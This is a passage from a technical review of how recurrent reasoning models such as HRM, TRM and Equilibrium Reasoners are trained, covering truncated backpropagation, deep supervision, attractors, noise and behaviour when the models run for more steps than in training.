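Zhengyang Geng, who developed phantom gradients, and Zico Kolter, who co-created the DEQ, co-wrote *Equilibrium Reasoners*. Their model treats correct answers as attractors, but they train it with truncated BPTT instead of the implicit gradient, updating the weights once per supervision step as TRM does. They warn that when I − J is close to non-invertible, small errors in the solve cause large errors in the implicit gradient.

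Under this scheme, each block of steps brings the state closer to the current fixed point, and each weight update shifts that point by roughly (I − J)⁻¹D times the change in the weights. In the running example with w = 0.5, raising w by 0.001 shifts the fixed point by 0.004, and four steps reduce the state's distance from it by a factor of 16. With w = 0.99, the same change shifts the fixed point by about 11, and four steps reduce the distance by only 4%.

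Updating the weights more often greatly improved the score on Sudoku-Extreme. A version that ran 16 blocks with one loss at the end scored 51.8%. Adding a loss after every block but still updating the weights only once lowered the score to 47.1%, while updating after every block raised it to 74.7%. Splitting the state into fast and slow arrays and letting the model stop early on solved puzzles during training raised it further to 84.8%.

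The remaining changes aim to make correct attractors easier to reach. Training starts each puzzle from a random state, so the model cannot rely on one familiar path, and every step adds a little noise:

z ← z + 0.95(f(z) − z) + 0.01ε

where ε is a fresh random vector. Together they raised Sudoku-Extreme accuracy from 84.8% to 86.4% and accuracy on mazes from 44.9% to 82.2%. Running the trained model for longer and from many random starts lifted the scores to 99.8% and 93.0%. The mazes come from Maze-Unique, a variant of Maze-Hard in which each maze has only one solution, so the 93.0% is not comparable with the Attractor Model's 93.1%.

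## How many of the last steps to differentiate

The implicit gradient applies to a state that has settled, but a model that takes a fixed number of steps may stop before then. The best-known recurrent reasoning models train with a simpler method, truncated backpropagation through time (truncated BPTT). The model runs all K steps forward but backpropagates through only the last k, a number called the gradient horizon.

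As in TRM, the software runs the earlier steps without recording activations and detaches the state before the last k steps. The earlier steps still affect the answer because their state feeds the later ones, but the weight update omits their contribution to the gradient.

The running example has w = 0.5, x = 1, four steps, a target of 3 and a loss on the last step. Its exact gradient, −3.094, is the sum of the contributions from steps 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are −1.969, −0.844, −0.281 and 0. Truncation keeps only the first few terms of this sum.

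| Gradient horizon | Gradient | Part of the exact gradient | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.969 | 64% | −1.125 |
| 2 | −2.813 | 91% | −0.281 |
| 3 | −3.094 | 100% | 0 |

A horizon of 3 gives the exact gradient because the first step's share is 0. The shares here all have the same sign, so truncating further shrinks the gradient without reversing it. In a model with many weights, truncation usually changes the gradient's direction too, as happens with the one-step gradient.

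### The bias that truncation introduces

Small batches make the gradient noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. Truncation biases the gradient, and averaging over more data does not remove the bias.

In the running example with a loss on the last step, the bias does not change where training ends. Each step's contribution to the gradient is a multiple of the error in the answer, so the gradient is zero at any horizon when the error is zero. Training with a horizon of 1 still ends at w ≈ 0.81, where the fourth state is exactly 3.

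Truncation changes the weight at which training ends when the losses conflict. Suppose every step has its own loss and the state is detached after each step, so every loss has a horizon of 1. Full BPTT ends at w ≈ 0.89. The truncated version ends at w ≈ 0.92, where the exact gradient is still 1.23 and the total loss is 2.760 instead of 2.742. The fourth state overshoots the target, and the truncated gradient gives that overshoot too little weight because it includes only about half of w's effect on the state. Near w = 0.9, raising w by 0.01 raises the fourth state by about 0.052, of which the truncated calculation includes only 0.027.

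Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, prove a bound on the gradient error caused by training on a short window of a sequence. Their models read one new input per step. The state at the start of the window is wrong because the model has not read the earlier inputs, and the gradient lacks the losses that come after the window. They assume that a product of n consecutive Jacobians has a norm of at most Cρⁿ, for some constant C and some ρ below 1, so a single Jacobian may stretch the state but long products must shrink. Under this assumption, the error in a step's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with the step's distance from each end of the window.

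A recurrent reasoning model carries its true state into the differentiated steps, so only the backward error remains. With a loss on the last step, the same assumption limits the size of the omitted part of the gradient to

C × ℓ × B × ρᵏ / (1 − ρ)

where ℓ is the largest slope of the loss with respect to the state and B is the largest local derivative D(t). In the example, C = 1, ρ = 0.5, ℓ = 1.125 and B = 1.75, so the limit is 1.97 at a horizon of 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.49 at 3. The amounts actually left out are 1.125, 0.281 and 0. Each extra step multiplies the limit by ρ. Reducing it to a tenth takes 4 more steps at ρ = 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 230 at 0.99.

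The assumption is plausible near a solution, where the states converge. It may fail while several answers are still possible, because a small change in the state can then change which one the model reaches.

Schiller and Müller also cite earlier work that removes the bias by choosing the horizon at random and enlarging the shares of steps that the backward pass reaches less often. In the example, the software could always differentiate step 4, continue to step 3 half of the time with that share doubled, and continue to step 2 a quarter of the time with that share quadrupled. The gradient is then −1.969, −3.656 or −4.781. Its average over draws is the right value, −3.094, but no single draw gives it, so the gradient is noisy.

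### The training algorithm of HRM

The HRM of Wang and colleagues has two modules, each a four-layer Transformer with its own weights. The low-level module L updates a fast state z_L, and the high-level module H updates a slow state z_H. The fast state changes several times while the slow state stays fixed, then the slow state changes once, and the cycle repeats. In the experiments, a supervision step consists of two cycles with two fast updates each:

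1. Update z_L twice and z_H once, then z_L once more, without recording activations.
2. Detach both states.
3. Update z_L and then z_H, with recording on.
4. Read the answer from z_H and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate through the two updates of item 3, and update the weights.
6. Detach both states again and carry them into the next supervision step.

Each supervision step applies a module six times, which makes 24 layers, and the gradient covers the last two applications, or 8 layers. The error passes from the output layer through the final H update and then the final L update to the layer that encodes the puzzle. Over 16 supervision steps, the effective depth is 384 layers.

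Researchers call the repeated losses deep supervision. Suppose the running example has two supervision steps of two inference steps each. Starting from 0 with w = 0.5, the first block gives the states 1 and 1.5. The error and the gradient are both −1.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.65. The second block starts from 1.5, which the software treats as a constant, and reaches 1.975 and then 2.284. The error is now −0.716 and the gradient is −0.716 × (1.975 + 0.65 × 1.5) = −2.113, which raises w to 0.861. The four inference steps produce two weight updates, and each backward pass goes through only two steps.

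Detaching also makes carried states lag behind the weights. The second block started from 1.5, but a model with w = 0.65 would have reached 1.65 after two steps. Learning rates in practice are far smaller than 0.1, so the lag is usually slight.

Wang and colleagues say they supervise this way because the high-level module gets feedback more often and the extra losses act as a regulariser. They cite work on deep equilibrium models in which this kind of supervision stabilised training better than penalties on the Jacobian.

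### The dispute over HRM's fixed point

Wang and colleagues justify the short horizon with fixed-point theory. In an idealised HRM, the fast state reaches an equilibrium during each cycle, and the slow state reaches one over many cycles. The implicit gradient then applies, and they keep only the first term of its series, the one-step gradient. They make this approximation twice, once for the slow state and once for the fast state inside it.

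Hierarchical Reasoning Model supports its fixed-point assumption with a plot of the forward residual, the size of the change that each update makes to a state, which is zero at a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the slow state's residual in this plot stays clearly above zero at every step. The fast state's residual moves toward zero only after many cycles, and even then remains well above it. The plot also comes from a model with seven cycles of seven fast updates, whereas every experiment used two cycles of two. With two cycles of two, only four updates come before the ones that carry gradients, and by then the fast state has been updated only once since the slow state last changed. Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that the state is unlikely to have reached a fixed point when HRM applies the theorem.

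HRM's design also conflicts with the assumption that its states have settled, which the theory behind its gradient requires. Each update of the slow state moves the fast state's equilibrium, so the fast state has to start converging again. Wang and colleagues present this continued activity as a strength, arguing that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early, after which further steps compute almost nothing.

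HRM can still train without a fixed point, because its gradient is truncated BPTT with a short horizon, which can be computed at any state. But the theorem then gives no reason to expect the omitted terms to be small or the gradient to resemble the one at an equilibrium.

### What the supervision steps contribute

According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, an independent analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation attributed most of HRM's gain to deep supervision. Accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles was 19% with a single supervision step and 39% with several. Replacing the nested recursion inside each supervision step with an ordinary single pass through a network lowered accuracy only from 39.0% to 35.7%.

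The small gain from the inner recursion has two possible explanations. Extra inner updates may be of little use on these puzzles, or HRM may not have learned to use them because its gradient did not cover them. TRM tests the second explanation on Sudoku.

### TRM differentiates a full recursion

TRM backpropagates through only the last of the three recursions in a supervision step, so gradients pass through 7 of the 21 network applications (six updates of the latent array z and one of the answer y). Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that training teaches a recursion to improve any pair of y and z. If that works, the two recursions without gradients should also improve the pair before the third begins. This argument does not rely on a fixed point.

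The ablation on Sudoku-Extreme changed only how many of the last steps gradients passed through. TRM solved 56.5% of the puzzles with gradients through only the last update of z and the last update of y, as in HRM, and 87.4% with gradients through the full recursion. The one-step version scored about the same as HRM (55.0%). The 31-point gap between the two versions is the largest in the ablation table. The next largest came from reducing the recursion to two cycles of two latent updates, which lowered the score to 73.7%.

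The size of the gap matters because TRM's scores vary between runs. Glass and colleagues retrained TRM with a slightly modified recipe and two random seeds. The best checkpoints scored 88.4% and 88.1%, but the final weights scored 70.0% and 84.6%, because accuracy on unseen puzzles fell late in training. A gap of 5 or 10 points between two single runs of TRM could therefore be chance, but a gap of 31 points probably is not.

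Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried two alternatives. The first differentiated only the last four of the seven updates, a horizon between HRM's and TRM's. It did not improve generalisation at all, though the paper gives no score for it. The second replaced the recursion with a fixed-point solver from a library for deep equilibrium models, which should have better justified the one-step gradient. Training became slower and generalisation worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau infers that reaching a fixed point is not essential, which fits the Attractor Model's poor results at TRM's size.

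A horizon can be short compared with the model's memory and still work. The Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (STRM) of Glass and colleagues replaces the nested loops with one loop of 21 identical updates, of which the last 7 carry gradients. Its single state is a gated average:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s, x)

Each of the 512 numbers per cell has its own fixed rate a, from 1 (fastest) to 1/49 (slowest). The answer comes only from the slower half, whose rates are about 1/7 or less. After 7 updates, the network outputs from those updates make up about 66% of a number with rate 1/7 and about 13% of a number with rate 1/49. The rest comes from earlier outputs, which the gradient treats as constants. STRM's final weights nevertheless scored 91.2% on average, compared with 77.3% for the retrained TRM.

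The horizon also affects how a model organises its state. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* trained HRM from scratch twice on Sudoku, once with the one-step gradient and once with BPTT inside each supervision step. It then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each state down into a small number of active features, and removed 50 features at a time. Accuracy per cell fell by 1.6 points in the one-step model and by 29.6 points in the BPTT model. Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by almost exactly as much as removing the 50 most active ones, so neither model concentrated its reasoning in a few features. The comparison doesn't show which model solves more puzzles.

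### URM cuts off the early loops

Gao and colleagues' Universal Reasoning Model (URM) has one state and applies one block eight times per supervision step. The first two applications, or loops, carry no gradient. The paper defines the loss as the sum of the cross-entropies after every loop that carries a gradient, so shortening the horizon also removes the losses on the early loops.

They tested every horizon from 1 to 8 with a two-layer block on ARC-AGI-1. The one-answer column gives the percentage of tasks the model solves with one submitted answer, and the 1,000-answer column gives the percentage for which at least one of 1,000 sampled answers is right.

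| Loops with gradient | Loops without | One answer | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.25 | 66.88 |
| 7 | 1 | 37.75 | 65.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 39.13 | 66.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 39.50 | 65.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 38.75 | 65.88 |
| 3 | 5 | 36.88 | 63.88 |
| 2 | 6 | 34.25 | 61.75 |
| 1 | 7 | 22.50 | 52.38 |

Gao and colleagues call cutting two loops the best choice, but in their results, cutting three scores slightly higher with one answer, and cutting two only ties with cutting none with 1,000 answers. Differentiating through the early loops does only modest harm. The gap between 36.25% and 39.50% is 13 of the benchmark's 400 test tasks, and the scores for horizons of 4 to 7 loops are all within 2 points of each other. The steep drop at a horizon of 1 is much stronger evidence, and it agrees with TRM's result.

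Truncation probably adds about 5 points, not the 14 that the paper's main results suggest. The full four-layer URM scores 53.8%, a version without its convolution (a small filter that mixes neighbouring positions) scores 45.3%, and a version listed as lacking truncation scores 40.0%. All four scores of that last version match those of a plain looped Transformer elsewhere in the paper, so it probably lacks the convolution too. If so, the effect of truncation is the gap between 40.0% and 45.3%.

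### A grid of horizons on Arithmetic

Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied the horizon in both of HRM's nested loops. Their Arithmetic task uses reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after its two operands, so 3 4 + 2 × means (3 + 4) × 2 = 14. The model sees the digits and the result and must fill in the hidden operators. Expressions have up to eight digits and therefore up to seven operators, which allows as many as 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Training covers results from 0 to 101. The test expressions combine digits in ways absent from training, and the out-of-distribution test also requires results from 102 to 201.

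All eight runs used the same forward computation of four high-level cycles with two low-level updates each. The gradient covered the last one, two, three or four high-level cycles and, within each of those, either only the last low-level update or both. In the table, each low-level or high-level update counts as one application of the four-layer network.

| Low-level updates per cycle with gradient | High-level cycles with gradient | Applications differentiated | In distribution, final | Out of distribution, final | Out of distribution, best checkpoint |
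|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.35 | 13.87 | 19.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 99.54 | 7.93 | 20.91 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 99.60 | 8.80 | 17.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 99.31 | 65.53 | 68.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 98.12 | 23.71 | 28.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.34 | 71.16 | 71.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 95.92 | 47.46 | 50.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 89.08 | 59.88 | 60.88 |

The settings (2, 2) and (1, 3) both differentiate six applications, but (2, 2) reached 71.16% out of distribution, while (1, 3) never exceeded 17.88% and ended at 8.80%. With (2, 2), the gradient covers the last two cycles without gaps, whereas with (1, 3) it reaches back three cycles but skips the first low-level update in each. Under (1, 3), the error can therefore pass from one cycle to the previous one only through the slow state.

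Seven of the eight settings scored above 95% in distribution, but their out-of-distribution scores ranged from 8% to 71%. A model that fits its training data has almost no gradient left at any horizon, so the horizon can matter mainly by influencing which of the many solutions that fit the data training reaches. For example, with the setting (1, 2), out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at 20.91% after a fifth of training, then fell to 7.93% as in-distribution accuracy reached 99.54%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that such runs learn regularities that hold only within the training range.

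The paper concludes that an intermediate horizon is best, but its results are too uneven to establish this. With one low-level update per cycle, extending the gradient from three cycles to four raised the final out-of-distribution score from 8.80% to 65.53%, which an intermediate optimum does not predict. All eight runs used the same random seed, and the paper does not report how much this score varies between seeds. If each run either finds a general procedure or fails to, a different seed might change the ranking of several settings.

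### Truncation in looped language models

With puzzles, researchers ask which horizon gives the most accurate model. Language models add a second question, because training them takes so much computation that a cheaper update frees a large budget. Schwethelm and colleagues separated the two effects in their study of looped language models. They fitted the loss of many models to a formula in which a looped model counts as an ordinary model with

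N_once + r^φ × N_rec

weights. N_once is the number of weights that the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block and r is the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be worth as much as r separate blocks. If φ were 0, the extra repetitions would add nothing.

The truncated runs differentiated only the last half of the loops, as in Parcae. This saved roughly 30% of training computation, which let the models train on about 32% more text for the same budget. The loss fell in every configuration tested, but φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38. Running a block four times had been equivalent to 1.87 separate blocks, and this dropped to 1.69. For eight repetitions, the figure dropped from 2.57 to 2.20.

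The benefit of the extra text therefore outweighed the harm from the weaker gradient, but each repetition became less useful. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that the early loops no longer receive an accurate training signal. The two-loop models, in which only the second loop receives a direct gradient, fit the formula worst, but leaving them out barely changes the result (φ = 0.37). φ also falls when fitted to the loss on factual questions (from 0.58 to 0.50) and on reading comprehension (from 0.71 to 0.67). The drop in the main fit is not large compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the estimate with full backpropagation, fitted to all 116 runs, is 0.41 to 0.53.

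Truncation also increases the computation the finished model needs for each word it produces, because when each repetition adds less, the best model for a given training budget is wider.

### Why the best horizon differs

Counting the horizon in layers makes the puzzle experiments easier to compare.

| Experiment | Layers run per supervision step | Shortest horizon | Best horizon | Longest horizon |
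|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 42 | 4 layers: 56.5% | 14 layers: 87.4% | 14 layers: 87.4% |
| Gao and colleagues, ARC-AGI-1 | 16 | 2 layers: 22.5% | 10 layers: 39.5% | 16 layers: 36.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues, Arithmetic, out of distribution | 48 | 8 layers: 13.9% | 24 layers: 71.2% | 48 layers: 59.9% |

In all three, the shortest horizon did far worse than the best one. TRM's result is compatible with URM's, because Jolicoeur-Martineau extended the gradient through only one full recursion and did not test whether including earlier recursions would help or hurt. Differentiating every step reduced performance slightly on ARC-AGI and more on Arithmetic, though the Arithmetic result comes from a single seed.

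Two competing kinds of error would produce this pattern. A short horizon biases the gradient by leaving out the effects of earlier steps, while a long one adds noisy terms that have passed through many Jacobians. The best horizon balances bias against noise, so it should vary with anything that changes the Jacobians, including architecture, normalisation and task.

Deep supervision makes short horizons workable because each supervision step has its own loss, so an early block does not need an error signal from a later one. It does not help coordinate the updates inside a block. In TRM, the answer appears only after six latent updates, and the one-step gradient trains the network only for the sixth. The other five use the same weights, but that gradient does not reflect how an early update should prepare for a later one. This may be why the inner recursion added little to HRM and much to TRM,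 although the two comparisons used different puzzles.

The way the experiments fix computation explains most of the contrast with language models. Schwethelm and colleagues compare models at equal training computation, with more unseen text always available, so a less accurate gradient that takes less computation can give better results by letting the model train on more text. The puzzle experiments fix the forward computation, so saving computation in the backward pass doesn't allow more training. Small puzzle datasets would also limit the benefit, because a model that trains on 1,000 Sudokus can use the saved computation only for more training on shuffled copies of the same puzzles. In the runs of Glass and colleagues, TRM's performance declined late in training while its training accuracy kept rising, which suggests that extra passes can make results worse.

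## Running the model for more steps than it was trained on

Training applies the loss after K steps, but the trained model can run for longer. Every step uses the same weights, so the model can run for twice or 100 times as many steps without any changes. The loss at step K does not determine what happens in later steps, where the model may hold its answer, improve it or drift away from it.

The running example shows this if we add an output layer that rounds the state to the nearest whole number, so the answer is right when the state is between 2.5 and 3.5. Training on the fourth state gave w ≈ 0.81. The states at steps 3 to 6 are then 2.47, 3, 3.43 and 3.78, which round to 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the answer is right at steps 4 and 5 but wrong at every later step. Training on the fixed point gave w = 2/3. The states at steps 4 to 7 are then 2.41, 2.60, 2.74 and 2.82, so the answer is wrong at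 step 4 but right at every later step. A loss at step 4 favours w ≈ 0.81, because its error there is zero.

### Clocks and settled states

With w ≈ 0.81, the model's answer is right only during a short window of steps, so the model in effect uses the step count as a clock. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. A state starts at a positive number and falls by a fixed amount at every step, and the answer is "yes" while the state is positive. If the state starts at 10.5 and falls by 1, the answer stays the same for ten steps and flips at the eleventh, with no warning in the earlier answers.

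Some models are given the current step number. For the ARC-AGI puzzles, the model in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* adds a learned code for the step number to every cell's state, and it runs for 64 steps in both training and testing.

With w = 2/3, the model has learned to settle. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that a settling model's answer can never change again if the sizes of the state's remaining changes add up to less than the distance to the nearest state with a different answer. At step 7 of the example, the remaining changes add up to 0.18 and the boundary at 2.5 is 0.32 away, so the answer is safe. The condition applies equally to wrong answers, so a model can settle permanently on a wrong answer.

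### Mazes, overthinking and path independence

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They trained recurrent networks on easy problems, such as small mazes, then ran them for more steps on harder ones. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) showed that when these networks ran for very many steps, they lost solutions they had already found. The paper calls this failure overthinking.

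Their remedy changed both the architecture and the training. The architecture, which they call recall, gives the network the original problem at every step, as the x in z ← f(z, x) does, so the problem remains available even if the state loses it. Progressive training runs the network for a random number of steps without a gradient, detaches the state, and backpropagates through a random number of further steps. The network is therefore trained towards the same target from states produced by different numbers of steps, which discourages behaviour that depends on the step number.

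*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* reports that the network of Bansal and colleagues solved 99.9% of 13×13 mazes in 100 steps, 97.3% of 59×59 mazes in 1,000 steps, and 74.0% of 201×201 mazes in 2,000 steps. These figures do not show whether the drop at the largest size came from drift or from too few steps. The paper's own model, with 10,000 weights and cells that see only their neighbours, solved every maze at all three sizes but needed 13,000 steps for the largest.

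Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) named the desired property path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. For a given problem, a path-independent model settles in the same state wherever it starts, as the running example does with w = 0.5. According to Viakhirev and colleagues' summary, the paper found that path independence correlates with accuracy on problems harder than those in training. Path independence required shared weights and access to the problem during the iteration.

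*Equilibrium Reasoners* measures how much a model depends on its starting state with a gap computed from 128 random starts, where lower is better. An ordinary TRM had a gap of 3.58% on Sudoku and 28.60% on mazes. Training from random starting states reduced the gaps to 0.10% and 3.73%.

### Which models keep their answers

Viakhirev and colleagues tested the link between settling and extra steps. They trained small networks for 16 steps on 800 examples per difficulty level, then ran them for up to 128 steps on harder problems of the same size. These were Sudokus with more empty cells, graphs with a longer path between two nodes, and additions with longer runs of carried digits. For each network they estimated whether a small disturbance to the state shrinks, keeps its size or grows, and labelled the network settling, marginal or drifting accordingly.

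Of the 164 runs that had learned their task, 17 settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy by step 128. Among the others, 30% of the marginal runs and 22% of the drifting runs lost more than 10 points, and the worst lost 98. However, Viakhirev and colleagues found no significant link between settling and gains from extra steps across the pooled runs, after accounting for runs that shared a task and configuration.

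Huginn, a much larger looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, shows the same failure. It answered 69% of simple carry questions correctly after 8 loops, but after 32 or more it gave the same wrong token for every input. Viakhirev and colleagues trained a small add-on that pulls the state at later loops towards the model's own state at loop 8. This raised accuracy at copying digits after 128 loops from 0 to 100%, but extra loops still did not help the model solve harder problems.

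### Hard Sudokus after the sixteenth supervision step

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports a test of TRM far past its training limit. The model ran for 512 supervision steps instead of the usual 16, with no losses or weight updates, on 1,000 puzzles from a list of the hardest Sudokus collected on a players' forum. The MLP version of TRM mixes information between cells with a fixed pattern of weights instead of attention.

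| Trained model | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Share of the remaining puzzles solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69% |
| TRM with attention, separate training run | 52.1% | 72.6% | 43% |
| TRM with MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68% |

The table counts a puzzle as solved from the first time the model solves it, so it would overstate the performance of a model that later loses solutions, but this rarely happened. The first attention model never lost 859 of its 875 solutions, and it recovered the other 16 by step 512. The MLP model lost none of its 919. Extra steps therefore improved the answers to hard puzzles without causing lasting losses among those already solved.

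Half of the first model's late solutions came between steps 33 and 130. On these puzzles, the fast state was still changing by a median of 76% of its length per step at step 16, compared with 2.5% on puzzles already solved. The slow state changed most at the step that produced the solution, and then movement fell sharply. A tiny perturbation applied after that point in the most sensitive direction first grew about 28-fold, then shrank to 11% of its original size within 16 steps. In the MLP model, such a perturbation was typically still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps, so the settled state damped perturbations less reliably.

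The first attention model never solved 125 of the puzzles, and on these its state was still changing at step 512. The tdoku solver needs a median of 20 backtracks for them, against 27 for the puzzles the model solved in its first 16 steps, so they were not harder by the usual measure.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that extra supervision steps helped most on Arithmetic and Sudoku and did little on Game of Life, mazes and ARC-AGI. One Game of Life model was trained with up to 16 supervision steps and tested with up to 24. Its accuracy peaked at 63.75% at step 4, then stayed flat or fell slightly. Accuracy also peaked at step 4, at 63.76%, when the model had to predict 10 more rounds of the game than in training. The model evidently does not use one supervision step per round, which may be why more steps did not help.

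### Wrong attractors and near misses

A run that fails to reach the answer can be temporarily held back or permanently stuck. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied temporary delays in four models, including TRM and the Equilibrium Reasoner. They fixed a puzzle, varied the starting state continuously across a two-dimensional slice, and recorded how many steps each start took to converge. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the start could lengthen the run by orders of magnitude. Maps of these step counts were fractal, showing new detail at every magnification.

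Lai and colleagues trace the delays to saddle points. A saddle point is a state that pulls nearby states in along some directions and pushes them away along others, so a run can linger there before it escapes. When the researchers decoded such states, they found answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze paths that ended in a dead end.

They then followed a small looped Transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, many wrong answers were stable fixed points, and each run settled smoothly into a nearby one. About 150,000 training steps in, the wrong fixed points became unstable, turning into saddles. Accuracy jumped, but runs now took longer routes that passed near the old wrong answers.

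Extra steps are enough for a run near a saddle, but a run in a wrong attractor, one that decodes to a wrong answer, will stay there unless something pushes it out. Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause slowdowns, but their main evidence is a correlation between the complexity of the maps and the number of steps. The Sudokus that TRM never solved do not fit this conclusion neatly, because they are no harder for the solver program than the others. TRM's states on these puzzles kept moving, so they had not reached a fixed point, but they may have been circling inside a wrong attractor.

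### Adding noise and choosing among runs

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) uses random noise to try to free such runs. Its method, PTRM, adds noise to the latent array of an ordinary trained TRM at every supervision step. It runs many copies in parallel and keeps the answer that TRM's halting output rates most likely to be correct. On one puzzle that the plain model failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the solution. None of the first 5 runs solved it, and only one of the first 25 did.

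Choosing among many noisy runs helped more than running the model for longer. On a validation set of pencil puzzles, a single noisy run solved 80.0%, slightly fewer than the 81.2% solved by a run without noise. Choosing the best of 100 noisy runs raised the score to 94.6%. One run without noise that was 100 times as long, and so used the same amount of computation, solved only 83.4%.

The table shows the gain from extra steps separately from the gain from multiple runs. In the TRM rows, the long run and the many runs use equal computation. *Equilibrium Reasoners* instead ran 128 copies at the longer length, so its last column shows the combined gain from both.

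| Model and task | One run, trained length | One longer run | Many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, pencil puzzles | 62.6% | 69.4% (1,600 supervision steps) | 89.8% (100 runs of 16) |
| TRM, queens on 10×10 boards | 82.4% | 89.0% (320) | 94.9% (20 runs of 16) |
| TRM, queens on 16×16 boards | 48.1% | 68.8% (320) | 75.5% (20 runs of 16) |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, Sudoku-Extreme | 86.4% | 93.0% (64) | 99.8% (128 runs of 64) |
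| Equilibrium Reasoner, Maze-Unique | 82.2% | 88.9% (64) | 93.0% (128 runs of 64) |

About half of the Equilibrium Reasoner's improvement on Sudoku therefore came from running longer. On pencil puzzles, at least three quarters of the possible gain needed several runs, although that test set has only 49 puzzles. Glass and colleagues note that the highest scores among TRM's successors generally use many parallel runs, so a single-run score should not be compared with them.

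The method of choosing among the runs' answers also matters. Taking the most common answer instead of the highest-rated one gave 86.2% on the pencil validation puzzles. On the queens boards it did worse than one run without noise, with 80.9% and 43.1%, because correct runs were spread over several valid solutions while wrong runs often gave the same answer. On Maze-Hard, at least one of 100 runs was right for 95.7% of mazes, but the halting output picked a right answer for only 84.5%, and voting did so for 87.0%.

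*Equilibrium Reasoners* keeps the run whose state changed least over its last few steps. This matched or beat voting when the model had been trained with random starts. For an ordinary TRM, it could do worse than voting because some runs settled firmly in wrong attractors.

### Training choices that help

Several training choices aim to make the state settle on correct answers. Most published comparisons test them at the trained length, so they show whether a choice improves the model but not whether the model can run longer. In the table, only the last row, from Viakhirev and colleagues, involves extra steps. The other rows come from *Equilibrium Reasoners*.

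| Training choice | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting states | Sudoku-Extreme | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| Random starting states | Maze-Unique | 44.9% | 68.6% |
| Noise at every step, added to random starts | Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Noise at every step, added to random starts | Maze-Unique | 68.6% | 82.2% |
| Losses at steps 12 to 16 instead of 16 only | Sudoku-Extreme | 51.8% | 57.5% |
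| Learned halting | Sudoku-Extreme | 75.4% | 84.8% |
| Penalty on the last change of state | Harder Sudokus, up to 128 steps | 3% | 34% |

The penalty in the last row measures how far the state moves in the final training step and adds that distance to the loss. It has the strongest evidence of the methods for running longer, because Viakhirev and colleagues tested both removing it from one network and adding it to another. On the graph task, the network without it still reached 97% accuracy but lost up to 37 points when run to step 128. Adding it to a plain recurrent network raised accuracy on long additions from 12% to 88% and eliminated a drop of up to 91 points when the network ran past its trained number of steps. Penalising changes in the decoded answer instead of the state did not work.

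The penalty had no effect on the researchers' version of the Equilibrium Reasoner, and with it their deep equilibrium model stopped fitting its training data. The 34% counts any valid completion as correct, since most of these Sudokus have several, and uses whichever number of steps scored best on the test puzzles for each run. At the 16 steps used in training, the figure was 19%.

**Losses at several depths** train the model to hold an answer after it has found one, but their placement matters. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, losses at all 16 steps lowered accuracy, but losses at steps 12 to 16 raised it. The paper suggests that early states are still far from any attractor, so forcing them towards the answer conflicts with the route the model takes. Viakhirev and colleagues found that removing losses at intermediate steps left average accuracy about the same but made it vary more between seeds.

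**Starting from states the model has already reached** exposes it to later steps without a longer backward pass. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* keeps a buffer of states from earlier batches. Each new batch combines some of these with fresh starts, and training backpropagates through a fixed number of steps, then writes the resulting states back to the buffer. A state can pass through many batches this way, and if it already holds the solution, the loss trains the network to keep it. The paper attributes its models' ability to run longer to this replay together with noise and deliberate damage to the states. TRM also carries states forward, but only for up to 16 supervision steps.

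**Training with random numbers of steps** has less direct support in the 2026 work. Yang and colleagues used it for Ouro together with their penalty on the spectral radius, so its separate effect is unknown. Glass and colleagues use a weak form in their halting rule, in which one time in ten a puzzle must continue for a random minimum number of supervision steps even if the model predicts that its answer is right. This gives the model some practice at keeping a solution, but both models in their comparison train this way, so the comparison doesn't show the effect.

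Learned halting did much better than halting based on the true answer. When the software stopped each puzzle as soon as the output was correct, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell to 13.6%, and the model shifted towards using about one step.

Halting at test time keeps most of the accuracy of a long run while using far fewer steps. On a 2,048-puzzle sample of Sudoku-Extreme, the Equilibrium Reasoner solved 84.3% with 16 supervision steps and 96.1% with 1,024. When it could halt on its own, with the same limit of 1,024, it solved 95.3% in an average of 59 steps. To reach 93% accuracy, the model trained with random starts and noise needed about a quarter of the baseline's steps, and with halting it needed less than a tenth.

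## How predictive coding trains a recurrent network

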